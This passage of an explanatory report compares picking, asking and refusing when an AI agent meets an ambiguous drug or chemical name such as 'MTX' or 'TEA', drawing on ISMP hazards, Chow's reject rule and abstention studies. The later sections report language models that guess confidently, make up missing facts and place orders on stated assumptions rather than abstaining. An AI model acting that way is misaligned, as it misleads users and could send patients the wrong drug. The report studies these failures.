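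People can also ask a question that doesn't test the mistaken assumption. The pharmacist who received the order for Cartia questioned the dose, but could have tested the assumption that it was diltiazem by asking, "What is the active ingredient?"

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could pick the most useful question from a list when a problem lacked one fact. The best models chose correctly in more than 90% of school mathematics problems but only about half of the logic and planning problems. They often failed on logic problems that they could solve when they had all the facts, so being good at a task doesn't guarantee asking the right question about it.

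If the program can reach the writer, it can ask which substance they meant. Choosing a question is harder if it can only ask someone else for clues. For example, "MTX" in "MTX 12 mg/m² into a vein" could mean methotrexate or mitoxantrone. Asking about the schedule could be more useful than asking about the disease, because both drugs treat acute leukaemia.

Asking also helps only if the user can answer. An Italian patient who takes Flomax may not know whether it contains tamsulosin or morniflumate, but can probably say where they bought it or read the ingredient from the box. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw a similar problem in software, where DeepSeek-v2 often asked for technical details that a user was unlikely to know.

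Claude Sonnet 4 asked fewer and better questions in the same study because it searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find. It averaged 4.0 questions per problem, compared with 6.0 for Qwen 3 Coder, and got nearly as much information. An agent resolving a name can likewise check the rest of the document for a definition before asking the user. At some point it should stop searching and ask, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out mathematically how many failed searches should come first when people have limited attention.

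### When people give the wrong answer

Choosing from a list of candidates is like choosing from a drug menu, where health workers sometimes select the wrong item. ISMP (2020) included these selection errors in its ten most persistent medication hazards of 2019. They happen when someone types the first few letters of a drug name and picks the wrong one from several similar names on the screen. ISMP said that these errors had increased with the use of technology and might now be at least as common as errors with handwritten orders.

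The possible meanings of an abbreviation are especially likely to look alike, because they often share its letters. "Methotrexate" and "mitoxantrone" both begin with M and contain a T and an X. "Triethylamine" and "triethanolamine" have the same first six letters, so typing five letters, the minimum ISMP advises, would leave both on the screen. Adding CAS numbers may not help much, since few people know them by heart. A short description of each substance's use would probably be easier to check.

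When a pharmacist asks by telephone, the answer can be misheard. ISMP also listed misheard drug orders and recommendations among the ten hazards, and warned that they can cause errors if nobody verifies them. A pharmacist who telephones about "MTX" should therefore repeat the drug's full name, and preferably its purpose, before ending the call.

Confirming the drug's name may not catch an error elsewhere in the order. In an 18-month analysis of methotrexate errors, ISMP found cases in which patients with conditions other than cancer received the drug daily instead of weekly. Older patients confused about the schedule made about half of the errors, and health workers who prescribed, labelled or dispensed the drug incorrectly made the other half. Asking the user to confirm "methotrexate" but not "once a week" would not prevent these errors.

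People can also ignore or bypass a safeguard. ISMP continued to receive reports of unsafe overrides at automated dispensing cabinets, where staff take out medicines. Someone in a hurry may override a cabinet or dismiss a question about a drug name, though the two aren't the same. ISMP described these hazards without giving error rates, so we can't tell from its list how often people would answer a question about "MTX" incorrectly.

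Asking the user can add errors when a name almost always has its usual meaning. Suppose "MTX" means methotrexate in 99% of a clinic's orders. Always choosing methotrexate would give 10 wrong drugs in 1,000 orders. If the program asked every time and staff clicked the wrong line in 2% of cases, 20 orders would be wrong. Asking would reduce errors only if staff chose the wrong drug less than 1% of the time. Staff might also become careless if the answer was almost always methotrexate, so the program should ask only when the order doesn't already make the meaning clear.

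Some evidence suggests that well-timed prompts help. In the study of discharge letters, the use of abbreviations fell, though the study didn't measure wrong answers or drug errors. The prompt reached the right person at the right time. A doctor who has just typed "MTX" knows which drug they mean, but a pharmacist who phones the next day may reach a colleague who doesn't.

The software should put the full name in the order itself instead of relying on a definition elsewhere. For drug regimens, ISMP advises against acronyms with two meanings even if the hospital's order set defines them.

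## When should the step refuse, and how do the three policies compare?

A program can refuse to choose a substance for an ambiguous name even when nobody is available to clarify it. An automated purchasing agent processing orders at 2 a.m. may find "TEA" on a reagent list whose author has gone home. A program reading a ten-year-old patient record may never be able to reach the doctor who wrote "MTX".

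Refusing also prevents a wrong choice when none of the candidates fits. Suppose a protocol lists "TEA (1.66 g, 10 mmol)" and the program's list contains only triethylamine and triethanolamine. The mass and amount give a molar mass of 166 g/mol, while the two candidates have molar masses of 101 and 149 g/mol. A program that took the closest match would order triethanolamine. But 166 g/mol fits tetraethylammonium chloride (165.7 g/mol), which isn't on the list, so the program should order neither candidate.

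Refusing is more valuable when the action is hard to undo. A wrong drug in a draft order does no harm if a pharmacist corrects it in time, but nobody can take back an injection of mitoxantrone into the spinal fluid. A program can therefore wait to refuse until the ambiguous name affects a step that is hard to undo. It can look up prices for both meanings of "TEA", order the nine other reagents on the list, and stop only before it buys the TEA.

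When the step refuses, it should block the order and show the user which name caused the refusal, what the candidates are, and which missing fact would identify the right one. If it only leaves the field blank, the next program may fill it with a guess.

### What refusing costs

The most obvious drawback of refusing is delay. A paint shop waiting for xylene may lose an afternoon. Minutes matter for a stroke patient, so a program that rejected an order for "t-PA" and did nothing more could also harm the patient.

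People may also abandon the work or bypass the check. A nurse whose order for "MTX" is repeatedly refused may retype it as "methotrexate" just to get it through. The record would then contain a guess that looks like a considered choice. ISMP's reports of unsafe overrides at dispensing cabinets suggest that this is a realistic worry, but it is hard to find measurements of how often people bypass a refused drug name or how much delay refusals cause.

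In a chemistry database, refusing means leaving out a doubtful record, which can make the data less useful for training a model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict reaction products on 34,254 reactions that ChemEAGLE had extracted from articles. When they removed the 4,439 reactions with the lowest confidence scores, the share of correct predictions for new articles fell from 32.7% to 31.5%. In their benchmark, only 19% to 30% of reactions with such low scores were correct, so even quite unreliable records were worth keeping for training. A chemist who wanted to repeat one of those reactions would probably prefer a database that left them out.

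### Chow's rule

Pattern recognition researchers studied when software should refuse to classify an input long before language models existed. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for making this choice. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the rule assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to a rejection. The program should reject an input when the expected penalty for its best answer is higher than the penalty for rejecting. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give tumour diagnosis as an example of where this option matters, because a misdiagnosis has severe consequences and a reliable diagnosis takes expertise.

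For a name, let p be the probability of the most likely candidate, L the harm of supplying any wrong substance, and r the cost of refusing. Picking the most likely candidate costs (1 − p) × L on average, so the program should refuse when

(1 − p) × L > r, which is the same as p < 1 − r/L.

The program needs at least 99% confidence before it picks a substance if a wrong pick is 100 times as harmful as a refusal, but only 50% if a wrong pick is twice as harmful. A single confidence threshold for every name in a hospital or laboratory would therefore be too strict for some names and too lax for others.

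The program only has to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories in which rejecting is treated as 0.2 times as bad as an error. The threshold is then 80%, so true probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Similarly, a rheumatology clinic might not know exactly how often its doctors mean mitoxantrone by "MTX", but still have good reason to put the figure below 1%.

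In the made-up dermatology clinic from earlier, always picking triamcinolone for "TAC" gave 100 errors, all among the 370 ointment orders. Refusing every ointment order would avoid those errors, but it would also stop 270 orders that the program would have filled correctly. By Chow's rule, refusing the ointment orders is worthwhile if a wrong drug is more than 3.7 times as bad as a refusal (370 ÷ 100).

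Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose a hospital raises the chance of error it will accept from 2% to 3%, and the program now fills 100 more orders. Each has a chance of error between 2% and 3%, so two or three should be wrong. The hospital can make this estimate without finding out what the doctors meant, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the program's probabilities.

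### The expected cost of each policy

Chow's rule compares picking with refusing. To add the ask policy, and to allow for some mistakes being worse than others, we need a cost for each:

- Picking candidate i costs Σ p(j) × L(i,j), summed over every candidate j. Here p(j) is the probability that the writer meant j, and L(i,j) is the harm of supplying i when the writer meant j. The harm is zero when i and j are the same.
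- Asking costs c + e × L, where c is the cost of the question and e is the chance of a wrong substance after the answer.
- Refusing costs r.

The cases in this table are invented, and the costs are in arbitrary units. In every case, the most likely candidate has a 2% chance of being wrong, e is 0.002 and r is 10.

| Invented case | L | c | Picking | Asking | Refusing | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
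| Serious harm, and the writer can answer | 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 10 | Ask |
| Mild harm, and the writer can answer | 20 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 10 | Pick |
| Serious harm, but nobody is available | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 52 | 10 | Refuse |
| Extreme harm, and the writer can answer | 10,000 | 1 | 200 | 21 | 10 | Refuse |

When a wrong pick would do little harm, asking is more trouble than the errors it would prevent. A laboratory that asked about every "xylene" for cleaning glassware would waste its chemists' time. When the harm is serious, asking is much better than picking, provided somebody is there to answer. The 50 in the third row represents the burden of something like waking a consultant at night, and in that case the program should leave the order until morning.

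In the last row, the writer is available and nearly always gives the right answer, but the remaining 0.2% chance of error alone adds 20 to the expected loss, twice the loss from refusing. If a second, independent check doubled the loss from the act of asking to 2 but cut the chance of error to 0.02%, asking would again have the lowest expected loss, at 4. The value of r may also be too low here, since a patient who needs such a dangerous drug is often in danger without it.

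Refusing an order has a higher expected loss when users bypass the refusal. Suppose half the users whose orders the program refuses get around it by entering the most likely drug. With L at 1,000, their guesses add 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 10 to the expected loss of each refusal, bringing it to 20. Picking has the same expected loss, so refusing annoys the hospital's staff without reducing it.

### When the less likely substance is the better guess

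The most-common policy ignores differences in harm. In another invented case, a company makes fine chemicals and skin creams. Its staff use "TEA" to mean triethylamine 60% of the time and triethanolamine 40% of the time. Supplying triethylamine by mistake has a harm of 500, because a cream made with it would expose customers to a corrosive liquid. Supplying triethanolamine by mistake has a harm of 15, because it spoils a reaction.

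- Picking triethylamine costs 0.4 × 500 = 200.
- Picking triethanolamine costs 0.6 × 15 = 9.

Triethylamine is the more likely meaning, but guessing it has an expected loss about 22 times that of guessing the other meaning. It would be the better guess only if the chance that the writer meant it were above 97% (500 ÷ 515). Asking is better than either guess, since its expected loss is at most 2 when c = 1 and e = 0.002.

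If nobody can answer, picking triethanolamine seems slightly less harmful than refusing, at 9 against 10. These numbers are invented, so a gap that small doesn't justify buying a bottle that will probably be wrong. The harm of 15 for a wrong bottle also needs to be set carefully, because the wrong bottle leaves the chemist without the right one, just as a refusal does, and they may not notice until the reaction has failed. If a company set this harm below the harm of refusing, its software could buy harmless but useless bottles when it should refuse.

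### When the probabilities are wrong

The cost formulas depend on the program's probabilities being calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. For example, of the names it resolves with 98% confidence, 98% should be correct. Suppose a program calculates a 0.05% chance of error for an order when the true chance is 2%. With L at 1,000, it calculates the cost of picking as 0.5 instead of 20, so it picks when it would be better to ask, at a cost of 3.

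A higher threshold is harder to test. To be 95% confident that a program is wrong less than 1% of the time, a hospital would have to check about 300 of the program's answers and find no errors (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A rare abbreviation may not appear 300 times in several years.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each category, which did better than Chow's rule in a test on remote-sensing images. A hospital could do the same for drug names. If past orders showed that its software was overconfident about mitoxantrone but not about methotrexate, the hospital could require a higher probability before the software picks mitoxantrone.

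### When the right substance isn't a candidate

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that ambiguity rejection applies when an input could belong to more than one known category, and novelty rejection when the program has seen little or nothing like the input before. "MTX 20 mg into a vein" calls for ambiguity rejection, while the "TEA" that turned out to be tetraethylammonium chloride calls for novelty rejection.

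Chow's threshold is designed for ambiguity among listed candidates. It can fail when the writer meant a substance that isn't listed, because the candidates' probabilities always add up to 100%, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose a program gives one candidate 98% and another 2%, but there is a 5% chance that the writer meant something else. The leading candidate is then right 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of the time. With L at 1,000, the expected loss from picking it is 69, not 20.

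A developer can add "none of these" as a candidate, but has to estimate its probability without data on the missing meanings. Checks on the rest of the order are more dependable. A dose, route or molar mass that rules out every candidate is a reason to refuse, even if the program gives one of them a high probability.

### When the harm has no agreed number

The formulas require putting a death and an hour's delay on the same scale, which many people would object to, but they don't require much precision. With the other numbers from the first case in the table, asking has the lowest expected loss for any L between about 56 and 4,500, so two pharmacists whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of 80 could still choose the same policy.

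Adding up expected harms also hides who bears them. A thousand short delays and one death might add up to the same total, but a hospital has good reason not to treat them as equal. For its most dangerous procedures, it can set a rule outside the formula, such as never preparing a spinal injection from an abbreviated drug name, however likely one meaning is. Such a rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on a calibrated probability, but it will sometimes stop an order that everyone understood.

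### Do language models refuse when they should?

Researchers say a language model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests discourage abstention. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one that guesses equally well but sometimes admits doubt, so developers who train models to do well on these tests reward guessing.

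"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule applied to exam scoring. If returning the wrong drug is 100 times as bad as refusing, t is 0.99 and a wrong answer loses 99 points.

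Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties should ideally reflect real harms, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harms depend on the application and the users. Setting such penalties is easier for a hospital that buys software for one task. Their analysis also leaves out ambiguous requests. Their example is a question about "phones" that a model answers for mobile phones when the user meant landlines. "MTX" is ambiguous in the same way, so a model that did well under their scoring could still be wrong about what a doctor meant.

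Without an explicit threshold, a model may answer at a confidence far too low for a pharmacy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured when Gemma 27B, one of Google's open models, abstained over 1,000 trials. At 38.6% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. By Chow's rule, that threshold makes sense only if a wrong answer is about 1.6 times as bad as no answer. Giving the model an explicit threshold helped only in part, because it gave its own confidence too little weight. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

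The broadest test of abstention, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), used older models. It gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg without stating the dog's weight. The main measure was recall, the share of such questions on which a model abstained. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing information, recall was close to zero. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

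Training two models to reason step by step made them abstain 24% less, on average. They often made up the missing facts, and sometimes gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. A carefully written instruction increased abstention in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, though they doubt it fixes the underlying weakness.

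These scores don't directly measure how often a model would refuse a drug name. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or asked for clarification. An agent that wrote "assuming MTX means methotrexate" and then placed the order might pass their test, but it would not have refused. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and training methods have changed since. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstain better when they are rewarded for efficient reasoning. Its tests include pairs of school mathematics problems, one solvable and one missing a necessary fact, so a model can't score well by abstaining every time.

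### Refusing outside the model

A developer can also leave the decision to ordinary code that blocks any answer with a confidence score below a threshold. The score could be the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that this separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Even at 0.86, the wrong answer scores higher in about one pair out of seven.

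The researchers used this score to train a model to reply "I'm not sure" when its confidence is low, which removes the need for a separate check. For drug names, a separate check has an advantage because its threshold is much easier to change than one learned in training. A pharmacy can raise the threshold for chemotherapy and lower it for vitamins in a settings file.

Neither approach solves the basic problem with ambiguous names, because a model can be very confident that "MTX" means methotrexate even in a clinic where doctors use it to mean mitoxantrone. The code should therefore both count the candidates that fit the order and apply the threshold.

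### Checking a third of the output

ChemEAGLE passes its doubtful cases to a person, and its performance has been measured, although its cases are whole reactions, not names. Its scoring step estimates the probability that each reaction is correct and labels it high (at least 0.85), medium, or low (below 0.5). Chen and colleagues had four chemists process 424 drawings in different ways and calculated the costs by assuming that a chemist earns $30 an hour.

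| Method | Time per drawing | Correct reactions | Cost per drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemEAGLE without review | 1.5 minutes | 81.7% | $0.11 |
| Review of medium and low scores only | 4.1 minutes | 96.6% | $2.16 |
| Review of everything | 10.5 minutes | 99.4% | $5.36 |
| Chemists working from scratch | 34 minutes | 98.4% | $17.16 |

The chemists who reviewed only the medium and low scores checked 35% of the reactions and removed most of the errors in well under half the time of a full review. With about 8.5 reactions per drawing, the partial review cost roughly $1.60 for each error it removed. Reviewing the rest cost about $13 for each further error. The full review is therefore worth it if a wrong reaction would cost more than $13, but wasteful if a few mistakes in a large dataset are tolerable.

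The partial review worked because the scores were well calibrated. On average, they differed from the actual share of correct reactions by 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the language model's self-reported confidence. An average gap of 0.02 works well for deciding which reactions to check first, but it would be too large for a drug order with a 99% threshold, where the decision may depend on whether the chance of error is 0.5% or 2%.

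The scoring step labelled 89% of the wrong reactions medium or low and passed the other 11% as high. Since about 18% of all the reactions were wrong, roughly half of those it sent to the chemists must have been correct.

Names could be harder to review than reactions. The chemists had the original drawing, which nearly always contained the answer. A pharmacist who reviews "MTX 20 mg into a vein" may find nothing in the order that shows which drug is meant, and would have to call the doctor. ChemEAGLE's confidence scores may also be less reliable on other material. When the team ran it on 19 whole articles, 90.8% of the high-scoring records matched Reaxys, an expert-curated database, compared with 96% to 97% correct on the drawings. Part of the gap is because Reaxys doesn't list every reaction in an article.

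### Errors and measured rates

No direct measurements are available for any of the three policies on ambiguous drug and chemical names. The table gives the closest rates, most of them from other tasks, and marks the errors that have no rate.

| Policy | What can go wrong | Closest measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most common | Picks the wrong substance without warning | 21% and 49% for general medical acronyms in two sets of hospital notes |
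| Ask | Misses the ambiguity and doesn't ask | 39% of gaps in database tasks, for the best of three models |
| Ask | Asks when the meaning is clear | 0% to 93% of complete software tasks, depending on the model and prompt |
| Ask | Gets a wrong answer from the person | No measured rate |
| Refuse | Answers when it should have refused | Nearly 100% on medical questions with missing information, for models from 2025 or earlier |
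| Refuse | Stops something that was already right | About half of the reactions that ChemEAGLE sent for review |
| Refuse | Delays the work or causes people to abandon it | No measured rate |
| Refuse | Leads people to bypass the check | No measured rate |
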